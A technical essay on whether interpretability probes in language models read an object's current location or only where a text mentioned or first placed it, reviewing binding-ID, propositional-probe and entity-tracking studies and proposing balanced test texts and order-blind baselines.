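The operation is associative, meaning that the grouping of the items in the formula doesn't matter, although their order does. Each additional layer can double the number of events that the model has combined, so eight events take three layers and sixteen take four. The other method begins with parity, which is whether an even or odd number of swaps would produce the arrangement. A model can compute parity in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. The model then works out the rest of the arrangement by combining events in groups as before.

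Combining events in this way avoids a limit that Mozer and colleagues describe. In general, a new state depends on the previous state and the latest input:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers as it passes from token to token. If the model computes each state from the one before, each new state has to be in a higher layer than the last, and eventually the model runs out of layers. Lower layers at later tokens also can't use a state computed in a high layer. If events can be merged in groups, the model needs far fewer layers. Mozer and colleagues caution that proving some transformer can do this doesn't show that training will produce one.

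The small models' task forces them to combine events, because which item a swap moves depends on all the earlier swaps. The Boxes texts name objects explicitly, so CodeLlama-13B doesn't have to do this, and Tang and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason for the difference. Oh and Demberg's swap results complicate that explanation, since the instruction doesn't name the objects that move and their models still showed no sign of a full update. But a model can easily apply a single swap when the question comes, by looking in the other box. After ten relevant swaps, a model that waited for the question would have to follow up to ten redirections in its remaining layers. A pretrained model that handled texts with many swaps well would therefore be a much better place to look for a running state.

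Training on rearrangements doesn't always teach a model to track the complete state either. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained small transformers to give the running result after each step of 100-step sequences. One task had 12 possible arrangements, which fall into three classes of four. From step 17 onwards, a model predicted the right class 99.96 per cent of the time but the right arrangement only 24.98 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the four arrangements in the right class would give almost exactly the same result, 25 per cent.

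Linear probes on the same kind of model could recover the class but were near chance on which member of the class was correct. This failure is much easier to interpret than that of the global probes in the Boxes task, because the probes recovered a related fact from the same vectors and the model's own answers lacked the information the probes failed to find. In the Boxes task, the mention probes did recover a related fact, but Tang and colleagues would still need to compare the global probes with the model's answers about all seven boxes for the same text. If the model answered all seven queries correctly and the global probes still failed, it must have used retrieval or a record that the probes couldn't read. If the answers were also wrong, we would learn little from the failed probes about how a competent model works.

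Zhang and Li also give an example of positive evidence for a running state. In recurrent networks trained on a larger set of arrangements, they found a few directions in the activations that encoded the class of the current arrangement. They swapped the components along these directions between two runs, then gave both runs the same remaining inputs. In each run, the network predicted classes that followed from the state it had received.

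### If the question came first

All the Boxes experiments described so far put the query after the story. A left-to-right model processes the story before it reaches the question about Box 1, so it would have to keep track of all seven boxes to have the answer ready. Tang and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain their result, because current models tend to compute only what is relevant to their goal. Putting "What does Box 1 contain?" at the start would let a model track only that box.

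*Represented but misread* (2026) tested a change of this kind, though not on objects and locations. It compared each of two models, Apertus and OLMo 2, before and after further training that made the model worse at reading off the right answer from a text. To locate the difference, it copied activations at layer 16 between the earlier and later versions. When the question came at the end, copying the activations for the text transferred little of the difference, while copying those for the tokens after the text transferred much or all of it.

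When the question came before the text, the tokens after the text transferred the whole difference in one of four cases and between 42 and 49 per cent of it in the others. The question itself transferred between 18 and 53 per cent in three cases, and activations within the text also contributed. Moving the question therefore changed where in the input the models did the relevant processing, but it didn't move all of that processing into the text.

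Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for the Boxes task. It would need little more than a new first sentence that identifies the queried box and new incremental probes trained on all layers. If recall and precision for that box rose at the operation sentences, the models would be able to track its contents through the text when the question comes first. If the scores stayed near 29 and 13 per cent, the case that these models rely on retrieval would be considerably stronger, because they would still be working out the contents only at the end.

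## Is the probe reading the current location or a location written earlier?

Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a model gathers a box's contents only once the query names the box. Until then, its activations may just hold each statement as the text gave it, including the statement that the apple is in Box 0. Researchers call the model's link between "apple" and "Box 0" a binding. A probe that picks up this binding gives the right location for every object that stays where it started, but the wrong one for the apple after someone moves it.

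A binding probe has to decode which object is in which box, not just which objects and boxes the text mentions. Suppose one text says that the apple is in Box 0 and the peach is in Box 1, and another text has them swapped. Both texts name the same objects and boxes, so a perfect mention probe gives the same output for both, but a binding probe has to give different outputs.

A binding can also be out of date. If the first text then says that someone moves the apple to Box 1, its opening sentence still pairs the apple with Box 0. In a left-to-right model, the vectors at "apple" and "Box 0" in that sentence can't contain information about the move, because the move comes later in the text. A probe that reads those vectors can at best recover the declared location. If the model encodes the move at all, it must do so at later tokens.

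### Binding identifiers

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied binding with short texts about people and countries. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city Bob lives in. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives a person and their country the same abstract tag, which they call a binding ID, and answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's.

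They also proposed that the model attaches the tag by simple addition. If E is the k-th person in the text and A is the k-th country, their vectors are

Z(E) = f(E) + b(k)

Z(A) = g(A) + c(k)

where f(E) and g(A) represent the words themselves, and b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of tag k. If this is right, a researcher should be able to exchange the tags without touching the names.

To do this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two tags by averaging over 500 samples with different names and countries to cancel out the contribution of the words. They then added the difference to one country's vectors and subtracted it from the other's. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, measured against the original pairs.

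| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| countries | 0% | 3% |
| people | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the tags on one side made the model give almost every person the other person's city. Swapping them on both sides restored the original pairs, as expected if the model pairs people with cities by matching tags. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. These results are stronger evidence than a probe score because the interventions changed the model's answers as predicted.

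Tags estimated from other kinds of text also work on the capitals task. With three pairs, where guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, tags from texts about fruits gave 80 per cent accuracy, and tags from texts about colored shapes gave 71 per cent. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in all sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models, though they also found a question-answering task in which the model binds in another way.

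A tag is different from a token's position. When Feng and Steinhardt edited the position information to swap the places of the two people's vectors, the answers hardly changed. The tag moves with the vector, but it is still effectively a number in a list, such as "pair 1" or "pair 2".

None of this required the model to change a pair. If someone moves the apple, the model could give it a new tag, or it could keep the old tag and deal with the move later. The swap experiments by Oh and Demberg suggest that the model does the second, leaving the original pairs unchanged until the question comes.

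### More than one way to retrieve a pair

A typical Boxes text has many more than two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists and found that retrieval by list number becomes unreliable in the middle of the list. They identified two other ways models find the missing half of a pair, and built texts in which each way would lead to a different answer.

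In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers ran the model on the second text and copied the vector at the last token into the run on the first text.

| What the copied vector contributes | New answer in the first text |
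|---|---|
| a list number, "the second pair" (positional) | jam |
| the name in the question, "Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| a pointer to the answer itself, "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?". In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", because "tea" comes later. The model therefore can't find Tim by looking for a vector at his name that contains "tea". It needs a pointer to Tim, which it has to obtain at an earlier step.

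When the list had 20 groups of words, a group's number in the list largely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers for those in the middle. Many of the other answers were words from groups near the correct one, as if the model encoded the number only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms partly compensated for this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

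This makes a location probe's failure in the middle of a long list hard to interpret. A probe that relies on list numbers may fail on the fourth object out of nine even though the model can still find that object by name.

Every name in these lists belongs to exactly one group, so finding the right group gives the answer. In the Boxes example, though, the apple occurs with both Box 0 and Box 1, and Box 1 occurs with the peach, the watch and the apple. Looking up the apple's partner gives two boxes, so the model needs something beyond binding to choose the current one.

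*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a binding index follows the order in which a text introduces entities or merely the order of the words. It kept the introductions fixed and rearranged the later mentions, and the index-based mechanism still worked. An index that depends on the introduction would make it easy to find a declared location, but it wouldn't show that the location has since changed.

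### From bindings to statements

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) uses bindings to read whole statements from a model's activations. Each text describes two people and gives each a country, an occupation and a favorite food, so the probes should recover six statements, such as "Carol lives in Italy" and "Samuel works as a cleaner." The model is Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

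The method begins with four sets of detectors, for 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. Each value has a direction in the activations, which is the average activation vector for that value minus the average over all values of its kind. At every token, the detector compares the token's activation vector with these directions and outputs the best match, or nothing if no match exceeds a threshold. These detectors are essentially mention probes for single tokens.

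To join a name to a value, the researchers needed to find the part of the activations that holds the tags, which they call the binding subspace. They started from a text with two people and two countries and moved the tags to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they nudged the vectors for the names in a direction x and the vectors for the countries in a direction y. If F(x, y) is the average probability that the model gives to the right country, then F(0, 0) is about 0.5, and it rises when x and y work together as a matching tag. The matrix of second derivatives,

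H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

shows which combinations of directions have this effect. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough to exchange bindings between people. For each country, food or occupation that the detectors find, the method picks the name whose vector is most similar within this subspace and outputs the pair as a statement.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes an advantage of building statements from parts in this way, which is that the method can start with probes for concepts and then extend them to propositions. Even in this small world, 131 directions and one binding subspace cover 60 × 71 = 4,260 possible statements.

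Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on texts made from a fixed template, then tested them on new template texts, on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote about the same kinds of facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly. Exact match is the share of texts for which the output contains all six correct statements and no others. The Jaccard index, which gives partial credit, is the number of statements found in both the output and the right answer, divided by the number found in either.

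| Texts | Exact match, probes | Exact match, asking the model | Jaccard, probes | Jaccard, asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Feng and colleagues note that random guessing would score close to zero, but a better comparison is a method that detects every mention and cannot tell which ones belong together. They ran one by replacing the binding subspace with 50 random directions. On the template texts, exact match fell to zero, while the Jaccard index was still 0.33. Assigning all six values to the same person would give the same index, since three statements would be right and the predicted and correct lists together would contain 6 + 6 − 3 = 9 different statements, giving 3/9. The improvement from 0.33 to 0.99 is therefore the part of the score that depends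 on binding.

The propositional probes are much less likely than the local probes of Tang and colleagues to be detecting only the word the model is about to say. They read the tokens of the passage itself, and Feng and colleagues tested them when the model's answers were wrong. With the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front of the template texts, the model's answers had a Jaccard index of 0.49, but the probes stayed at 0.99. After the researchers trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly, its answers scored zero and the probes still reached 0.68, although they got all six statements right in only 9 per cent of texts.

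In another test, the texts gave the genders of people in stereotypically male or female occupations. The probes were less biased than the model's answers, but some bias remained. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* later reported that a different method of reading the bindings was 95 per cent accurate on texts that fit the stereotypes and 94 per cent accurate on texts that contradicted them.

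The method may struggle with a text as crowded as the Boxes example. In a text of three sentences, each about a different person, the similarity measure didn't clearly distinguish the second person from the third. Feng and colleagues suggest that the measure may be too noisy for more than two people. It still worked when long passages were inserted between a name and its country, and for most orders of names and countries, but not for nested orders.

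### Nobody in these texts moves house

None of these tests changes a fact after stating it. Each template gives a person one country, one food and one occupation. GPT-3.5 wrote the short stories from instructions to incorporate the facts, with no mention of changing them, and the labels remained those of the original template. The texts with long insertions or unusual word orders don't revise any facts either. Feng and colleagues say future work would have to add changes of state.

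The high scores therefore support the claim that the model binds Carol to Italy, but they can't show whether the probes would update her location if she moved to Japan. The method as described outputs a statement for every country it detects and has no step for removing earlier statements. Given a text in which Carol lives in Italy and then moves to Japan, it would probably report that she lives in both. If someone takes the jar out of Box 2, the method would have no new location to report, and the old statement would remain.

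A researcher could add a rule that the latest statement replaces earlier ones. This would improve the output, but the updating would then happen outside the model. To find out whether the activations encode the current location, the researcher would need labels that change when the object moves and probes at tokens after the move.

### Declared and tracked locations

Ravulapalli and Chadha used the Boxes task to compare how well a probe reads an object's declared location and its tracked location, which takes later operations into account. They report scores between 0.54 and 0.87 for the declared location and between 0.00 and 0.29 for the tracked location. They conclude that the probe reads the value written in the text but not what that value became after later operations.

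This fits what they found with static lists of pairs, where the probe only has to read a binding. In one implementation, a probe on Pythia-1.4B identified the task paired with an entity 97 per cent of the time by the end of the model's training. Guessing among the tasks in the text, the present-set baseline, was right 17 per cent of the time. Probes on the smaller Pythia-410M did no better than this baseline, which agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that binding IDs appear only in larger models.

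But the Boxes result is hard to assess, because Ravulapalli and Chadha give it only two sentences and a row in a table. They don't name the models, say how many texts they used or specify the unit of the scores. If the scores are plain accuracies, a tracked score of 0.00 is surprisingly low, since picking one of seven boxes at random would be right 14 per cent of the time. A probe could do this badly if it consistently gave the declared location and almost every object in the test had moved. If most objects stayed put, as in the nine-object example, even a probe that read only declarations would get a much higher tracked score.

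How to interpret the result also depends on what the probe was trained to predict. If Ravulapalli and Chadha trained it on declared locations and then compared its output with both declared and current ones, the result shows that the declared location is readable, but not whether another probe could read the current one. If they trained it on current locations and it still gave declared ones, the result would be much stronger evidence that the current location isn't readable. The scores might also come mainly from texts the model got wrong, since their other tests of computed values focus on these. A model that simply repeats the declared location would get just those texts wrong, so the probe might be reading the model's mistaken answer.

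The global probes of Tang and colleagues help with the question of training because they were trained on current locations. They stayed below 30 per cent on the named objects. They could have scored far higher if the vector at the final "the" had contained every object's declared location, because for seven of the nine objects in the example, the first place written beside the object is also its current location. So in CodeLlama-13B, that vector seems to lack a readable list of declared locations as well. The most likely way to reconcile the two results is that Ravulapalli and Chadha read the location of only the one object named in the query, as their probes for static pairs do. A model could retrieve one declared location for the query without keeping all of them in one vector.

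### Testing values that a program computes

Computer programs also contain facts that change, since a variable can take a new value on any line. Ravulapalli and Chadha used CRUXEval-O, a set of short Python functions whose output the model has to predict. At the point where the answer should come, a probe read the input, which the text states, at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance, but read the output, which the model has to compute, at only 2.7 to 5.1 times chance.

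The output scores are still above chance, but many functions return values such as an empty list or True, so a probe that learned which outputs are common could beat an equal-odds guess without reading a computation. Ravulapalli and Chadha planned to look at texts where the model was wrong and set a minimum of 40 errors in advance, but they got between 7 and 12. None of the four models passed their test, which they describe more as a lack of data than as evidence that the information is absent.

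They had more success collecting cases from two standard sets of Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval. They ran the published solutions, recorded the final value of a variable, and tried to decode that value from the activations of four code models. How to interpret the result depends on what counts as chance. Vocabulary chance is 1/V, where V is the number of possible values across all texts, and the present-set baseline is 1/K, where K is the number of candidates in the text at hand.

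In this experiment, vocabulary chance was 10 per cent. Three of the four models passed the threshold of twice vocabulary chance, with probe scores of 28 to 37 per cent, or 2.8 to 3.7 times chance. But an average program contained only about three candidate values, so the present-set baseline was about 31 per cent. The probes scored 0.9 to 1.2 times that baseline, and the uncertainty range for each of the four models included no improvement over it. A probe that detected which values the program mentioned and picked one at random would do about as well.

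The probe agreed with the executed value more often than with the most recently written one (0.25 to 0.12), which hinted that it might be reading the current value. An intervention did not confirm this. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the model's activations towards the value the probe had decoded, which corrected 49 per cent of errors in the clearest case, but pushing them towards a wrong value also corrected 33 per cent.

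The present-set baseline guards against mistaking mention for state, but not against mistaking an object's declared location for its current one. In the Boxes texts, every box appears in the opening description, so V and K are both seven and both baselines are 14 per cent. In the example, a probe that read only the first place written beside each object would score more than five times that on the named objects. To rule out that explanation, a researcher has to compare the probe with a guess that repeats the declared location, or score the probe only on objects that have moved.

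### A case where the probe follows the value

Ravulapalli and Chadha also report a positive result. On programs designed to require following a variable's value, probes on six models recovered the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the present-set baseline, counting only cases where the model itself gave a wrong answer. On these errors, the probes also favored the variable's own value over the most recent one by a factor of 5.5. (Why a probe can be right when the model is wrong is a separate question, about how the model uses what it encodes.)

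This is the paper's best evidence that a probe can read a value that has changed, and it makes a general inability to decode computed values unlikely. But in 29 to 41 per cent of cases, the recovered value was the model's second choice for the next word, and the probe never did better than a method that used the model's own scores for the possible answers. So the probe may be reading an answer that the model has nearly produced at the end, even if the model kept no record of the value while it read the program.

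Ravulapalli and Chadha's description of their programs is also puzzling. They say that the right value is absent from the surface of the text, but in their present-set baseline they assume that it is one of the candidates in the text. Perhaps they mean that the text never writes the value next to the variable it ends up in. For instance, a program could set a to 3 and b to 7, copy b into a, then set b to 5. The value of a is now 7, although the only number written beside a is 3 and the latest number in the text is 5. A probe that gave the right value for programs of this kind would have to follow the copy. Ravulapalli and Chadha print no example program, and the public release of their preprint lacks some of the data and code, so other researchers can't yet check which kind of program the models saw.

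## Which test texts make mention and current location disagree?

A probe that reads only the last place written beside each object is right about eight of the nine named objects in the Boxes example. For those eight, the last written place is also the current one, so a different score or training method won't show that the probe ignores current location. Researchers need texts on which a probe's answer depends on which of four things it reads: the mention of the object, the place first written beside it, the place last written beside it, or its current place.

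### Five short texts

Suppose a world has three boxes and every text begins "The apple is in Box 3, the peach is in Box 1, the pin is in Box 2." The table, worked out by hand, shows the apple's box under each reading after a few more sentences.

| Sentences that follow | Named | First written | Last written | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the apple from Box 3. | some box | Box 3 | Box 3 | not present |
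| Move the apple to Box 1. Move the apple to Box 2. | some box | Box 3 | Box 2 | Box 2 |
| Move the apple to Box 2. Move the apple to Box 1. | some box | Box 3 | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| Swap the contents of Box 3 and Box 1. | some box | Box 3 | Box 3 | Box 1 |
| Move the apple to Box 1. Swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 2. | some box | Box 3 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
| Right out of 5 | about 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The removal identifies every probe that doesn't read the apple's current place, but it doesn't distinguish a probe that reads the first written place from one that reads the last. Two moves distinguish those probes, but the last written place is then also the current one, so a probe that reads either gives the same answer. The swap never names the apple, so the first and last places written beside it are both Box 3, where it started. Only the final text, a move followed by a swap, has a different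 box for the first written place, the last written place and the current place.

Box 3 is never the right answer in this set, so a probe could learn to avoid the declared box and pick one of the other two. It would then be right half the time when the apple is still in a box, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. A full set also needs texts in which the apple stays in Box 3 and texts in which it leaves and comes back.

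### The order-blind ceiling

The two texts with two moves contain the same sentences in a different order. A method that tracks which events occurred and how often, but not their order, must give the same answer for both texts, so it can be right about only one.

Zhang and Li define this limit for sequences in general. They call a model order-blind if its output depends only on the collection of events, with their counts. Whatever order the events came in, an order-blind method gives the same answer for the same collection, and it is right whenever the text ends in the state it chose. Its best choice is therefore the most common final state for that collection. Choosing at random among several states can't beat this, because the result is an average of their shares, and no average is higher than the largest share. The order-blind ceiling is the average of these best scores over all collections:

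C = Σ P(M) × max P(s | M)

Here M is a collection of events, s is a final state, the sum is over all collections, and the maximum is over the final states possible for each collection.

If a text contains "Move the apple to Box 1" and "Move the apple to Box 2", and both orders are equally common, the apple ends up in each box half the time, so a method that ignores order can get at most 50 per cent right. With n moves to n different boxes, in every order equally often, this ceiling is 1/n. If half of the texts have only one move and the other half have two, the ceiling is (100 + 50)/2 = 75 per cent, because a method that ignores order can get all the single-move texts right. A probe that scored 70 per cent on that mixture would give no evidence that it depends on order.

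Kim and Schuster's main operations name both the box an object leaves and the box it enters, as in "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3", whereas "Move the apple to Box 1" gives only the destination. When both boxes are named, a tally of arrivals and departures is enough to locate an object, so a probe could score 100 per cent on their main dataset without using the order of events.

A low ceiling doesn't rule out every shortcut. On the two moves, a probe that reads the last place written beside the object scores 100 per cent, twice the ceiling, because finding the last place uses order. A researcher can test for this shortcut too by using two swaps. If the apple starts in Box 3, swapping Boxes 3 and 1 and then Boxes 1 and 2 moves it to Box 2, while doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to Box 1. The ceiling for the apple is again 50 per cent, but the last place written beside it is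 Box 3 both times, so a probe that reads this place scores zero.

Even in these texts, the wording can reveal the answer. If the swaps are written as "Box 3 and Box 1" and "Box 1 and Box 2", the last box number in the text is correct whichever swap comes first. Reversing the boxes within each pair makes the last number wrong in both cases. A test set should use the two wordings equally often.

### Computing the ceiling for real texts

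Longer texts lower the ceiling on an order-blind method's accuracy, but only to a limit. Zhang and Li studied random sequences of rearrangements in which every rearrangement is equally likely at each step. They proved that the ceiling never rises as the sequences get longer, and that it approaches 1/f, where f is the number of arrangements that an order-blind method can't tell apart. Three items have six possible arrangements. The method can still work out the final arrangement's parity (even or odd) from the counts, which leaves three candidates, so f = 3 and the limit is 33 per cent. Guessing among all six would score 17 per cent.

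By their formula, the ceiling after ten such rearrangements is at most about 5 percentage points above that limit. Finding a single object is harder for an order-blind method. Each of the three candidates puts the apple in a different box, so in long sequences the counts are almost no help in locating it.

These results don't apply directly to texts that mix moves, swaps and removals in unequal proportions. For those, the researcher has to compute the ceiling from the program that generates the texts, by listing or sampling the possible orders of each collection and working out where each one ends. Counting final states in the finished test set would inflate the ceiling, because most collections of twelve operations will appear there only once, giving their most common final state a share of 100 per cent. Adding reordered versions of each text to the test set avoids this problem.

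A more direct way to use reordered texts is to check whether the output changes with the order. Zhang and Li shuffled the earlier inputs to their transformers and compared the full set of output probabilities. In 28 training runs, shuffling made little difference at positions beyond those where the models could give the exact state. A researcher could likewise give a location probe both orders of the two swaps. If its output is the same for both, it must be wrong about one of them.

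### How Kim and Schuster separate copying from tracking

Kim and Schuster reported accuracy separately for boxes whose contents had changed and boxes whose contents matched the initial description. Flan-T5's accuracy on the changed boxes was close to zero. This split is stricter than counting the operations on a box, as *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* did, because a box can gain an object and then lose it, and copying the initial description then still gives the right answer.

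Probe tests need to separate objects that have moved from objects that haven't, rather than boxes whose contents have changed from boxes whose contents haven't. In the Boxes example, the contents of Box 1 have changed, but the peach has been there all along, so a probe for the peach can be right by reading the location the text first gave. Kim and Schuster didn't face this problem because they counted an answer as correct only if it listed everything in the box.

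Separating changed boxes from unchanged ones rules out copying the initial description, but a probe could still succeed by reading the last place written beside an object. To make the task depend more on context, Kim and Schuster created a variant called MoveContents, which adds the operation "Move contents of Box N to Box M". This operation doesn't name the objects it moves. Suppose again that the apple is in Box 3 and the peach in Box 1. If the contents of Box 3 move to Box 1 and then the contents of Box 1 move to Box 2, both objects end in Box 2. If the two moves are reversed, the peach ends in Box 2 and the apple in Box 1. In both cases, the last place written beside each object is wrong. The order-blind ceiling, the highest accuracy possible without using the order of the sentences, is 50 per cent for the apple but 100 per cent for the peach, so researchers should compute it for each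 object.

MoveContents also brings back a shortcut that Kim and Schuster kept out of their main dataset. A MoveContents sentence empties Box N, so that sentence alone is enough for a probe to predict that every object is absent from the box, unless something enters it later. Asking about the destination box, or about a refilled box, avoids this shortcut.

Another of their variants, AmbiRef, has objects such as a big brain and a small brain. The text leaves out the adjective if the box contains only one brain, as in "Move the brain from Box 1 to Box 2." A reader then has to know which brain is in Box 1. The big brain may have moved since the text last used its full name, so a probe that looks for the last mention of that name can also get the location wrong in this variant.

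### Other texts that hide the object's name

*Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* describes a version of the Boxes task in which every move uses the "contents" wording. The paper calls the default version too easy because most sentences name the items they affect. However, small, standard five-layer transformers listed the contents of all boxes correctly in 97 per cent of the reworded texts and 85 per cent of the default ones.

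Length is one likely reason, since the default texts had 32 operations, while the harder ones had between 1 and 31, drawn so that about half would have no more than five or six. An average over such a mixture can be high even if the model often fails on long chains. A probe's score should therefore also be broken down by the number of events that affected the object, including events that never name it.

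In the HandSwap task of Rezaee and colleagues, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing. Pairs of people then swap what they hold, and the sentences describing the swaps name the people but not the items. When Llama 3 70B answered without written reasoning, it was right every time about what a person was holding after one swap. It was right 58 per cent of the time after two swaps and 38 per cent after three, which is not much better than guessing among three options. Texts with a single swap can therefore show that a probe doesn't just read the last place the text gave for an object, but they are a weak test of whether a model can track a series of swaps.

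HandSwap can't separate the first written place from the last, because each item appears beside a holder only once in the text. Oh and Demberg's swap texts have the same limitation. Adding an ordinary move before the swap, as in the last of the five short texts, removes it.

Tang and colleagues adopted the wording "the apple is in Box 0" to block simple copying. This wording doesn't change where any object is or which box appears beside it first or last in the text, so all four readings stay the same.

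Their texts also don't test whether a model tracks which box an object is removed from. No object appears twice in the same world, so a model that stops naming the jar after reading "Remove the jar" will be right, whichever box the sentence mentions. Tang and colleagues tested this separately with texts that repeat or reintroduce an object.

### Numbers that never appear in the text

In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models a similar task with numbers in place of locations. Three people start with some points, then gain, lose or transfer points over a list of updates, and the model is asked how many points one person has at the end. In one item, Leo starts with 15, gets 2 from Carol, then loses 2 and 3, so the answer is 12. The number 12 doesn't appear in the text, so copying a number from the text would give the wrong answer.

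A fixed rule discards and redraws any item in which the person in question is never affected or ends with the starting number. Copying the initial value therefore scores zero on the main items. However, a method can also safely rule out the initial value, just as it could rule out Box 3 if the apple never ended there. This helps little when many numbers are possible, but it would help much more with three boxes. Hou and colleagues have a separate set of items in which the updates cancel out and the initial value is correct, so a method that always avoids it would fail there.

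A method that ignores order could score 100 per cent on the main items, because gains and losses add up to the same total in any order. Yet the models answered only 31.7 per cent of them correctly without writing out steps, compared with 84.9 per cent for a single piece of arithmetic. So a text can be hard for a model without testing whether the model uses order.

Items that directly assigned a person a color, location or status were much easier, with 90 per cent correct under one of two scoring methods. If each new value replaces the one before, these items are like the two moves of the apple, and reading the last written value is enough to answer them. The difference is consistent with looking up a written value being easier than computing one, but the main items also require arithmetic and a different kind of answer.

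Hou and colleagues also used a design that would carry over well to location. They asked about the same sequence at three points, after the first, second and third update to the person in question. Average accuracy fell from 53 to 36 and then 30 per cent. If an object moved to three different boxes in turn, the story text would be the same for all three questions, so a probe that ignored the point in time would give the same answer each time and be right at most once.

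The other design redirects the updates to other people but keeps the starting numbers and the size and position of each update. In the Boxes task, the matching pair would be "Move the apple to Box 2" and "Move the peach to Box 2", since the apple moves in only one of them. When the question covered four people, the models scored 52 per cent if no updates affected those people and 23 per cent if any did. Most of the errors on the redirected items were answers that the length limit cut off, so these scores partly reflect how models format their answers.

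### Balancing the texts

Even with the right kinds of events, a text can reveal which objects have changed location by how often it names them. In the Boxes example, the text names the apple and the jar twice and the other seven objects once, and only the apple and the jar are no longer where the text first put them. A probe could therefore use mention counts to predict whether an object's first location is out of date. Adding sentences such as "Someone looks at the peach", which name an object without moving it, would fix this.

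The declared location can also predict the current one. To prevent this in a world with seven boxes, the texts should satisfy

P(current box = c | declared box = d) = 1/7

for every pair of boxes c and d, counting only objects that are still in a box. Reading the declared location then gives no advantage over guessing, and neither does avoiding it. The cases where c and d are the same should include both objects that never moved and objects that returned.

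| What to balance | Shortcut this closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How often each object moves or leaves | learning that the apple usually moves | anything the probe can read from the text |
| Current boxes for each declared box | copying or avoiding the declared box | the last written place |
| Mentions of moved and unmoved objects | treating a second mention as a sign of a move | the last written place |
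| Distance from the last mention to the question | favoring whatever the text named most recently | the last place written beside this object |
| Both orders of the same events | adding up events without their order | the last written place, if the events name the object |

Drożdż and Heilbron put neutral sentences such as "She glanced out the window" into their stories. Such sentences can vary the distance to the last mention without adding information about where things are.

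The wrong answer in a test should be a place where the object used to be. In another of Drożdż and Heilbron's tasks, each story has a correct and an incorrect continuation. In one short example, Dora puts a photo into a bag, and the incorrect continuation has her take it out of a drawer. The story hadn't mentioned a drawer, so a model can reject that continuation just by knowing which containers the story mentioned. If someone has moved a wallet from a bag to a box, the incorrect continuation should have them take it out of the bag.

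### Holding out objects, wordings and lengths

A probe may still memorize features of its training texts. Kim and Schuster tested for this in several ways when they trained T5, an encoder-decoder model, to answer the Boxes questions. In every version, they never used the same pattern of starting object counts per box, such as 2111111, in both training and testing. Otherwise, a model could learn a template such as "Box 2 contains the fourth object in the text" and fill in new names.

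In one test, T5 was trained on rare object names, such as "pomelo" and "furby", and tested only on common ones. It did slightly worse than on familiar objects, where it was almost perfect. In another test, the training examples had at most two operations and the test examples had up to twelve. Accuracy fell further, but T5 still got more than 45 per cent of the longer cases right. The largest change was to the wording, from sentences like "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3" to ones like "Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C." The training and test sets shared only the words "the" and "into", and accuracy was about 50 per cent for boxes affected by at least one operation.

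Testing on new names, phrases and lengths shows whether a method depends on particular ones, but not whether it reads the current location. A rule such as "take the last box written beside the object" works just as well with new objects and longer texts, so held-out texts also need swaps and reordered events. All the questions about one story, and all the reordered versions of it, should be on the same side of the train/test split, so that the probe isn't tested on a story it was trained on.

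Each of Tang and colleagues' probes covers a single object, so they can't be tested on held-out objects: a probe for the apple can't be used to locate a pomelo. One alternative is to end every text with "The pomelo is in Box", changing the object each time, and train a single probe to predict the box number. That probe could be applied to objects it wasn't trained on, but it would read the vector from which the model produces its own answer, so it might detect only that answer.

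## Which comparisons rule out that the probe reads only the words?

Swaps and reordered events show whether a probe's output depends on order. But researchers often work with texts they didn't design, and even with good test texts they need to know what score is possible from the words alone. They can compare the probe with a classifier that receives only the text, or run the same probe on an untrained network. They can also train the probe on arbitrary labels, or test how much the activations add to a stated baseline.

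### Word counts

The simplest comparison is with a classifier trained on how often each word occurs in a text, using the same labels as the probe. A common variant, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that occur in nearly every text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats both always giving the most common answer and a classifier trained on the text of the question.

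In the Boxes texts, word counts show which objects the text has named, but not which object is in which box. A word-count classifier can't beat the order-blind ceiling, because the word counts depend only on which events occurred and how often. A probe that clearly beats a well-trained word-count classifier is probably reading more than mention, but it may be reading only the declared location.

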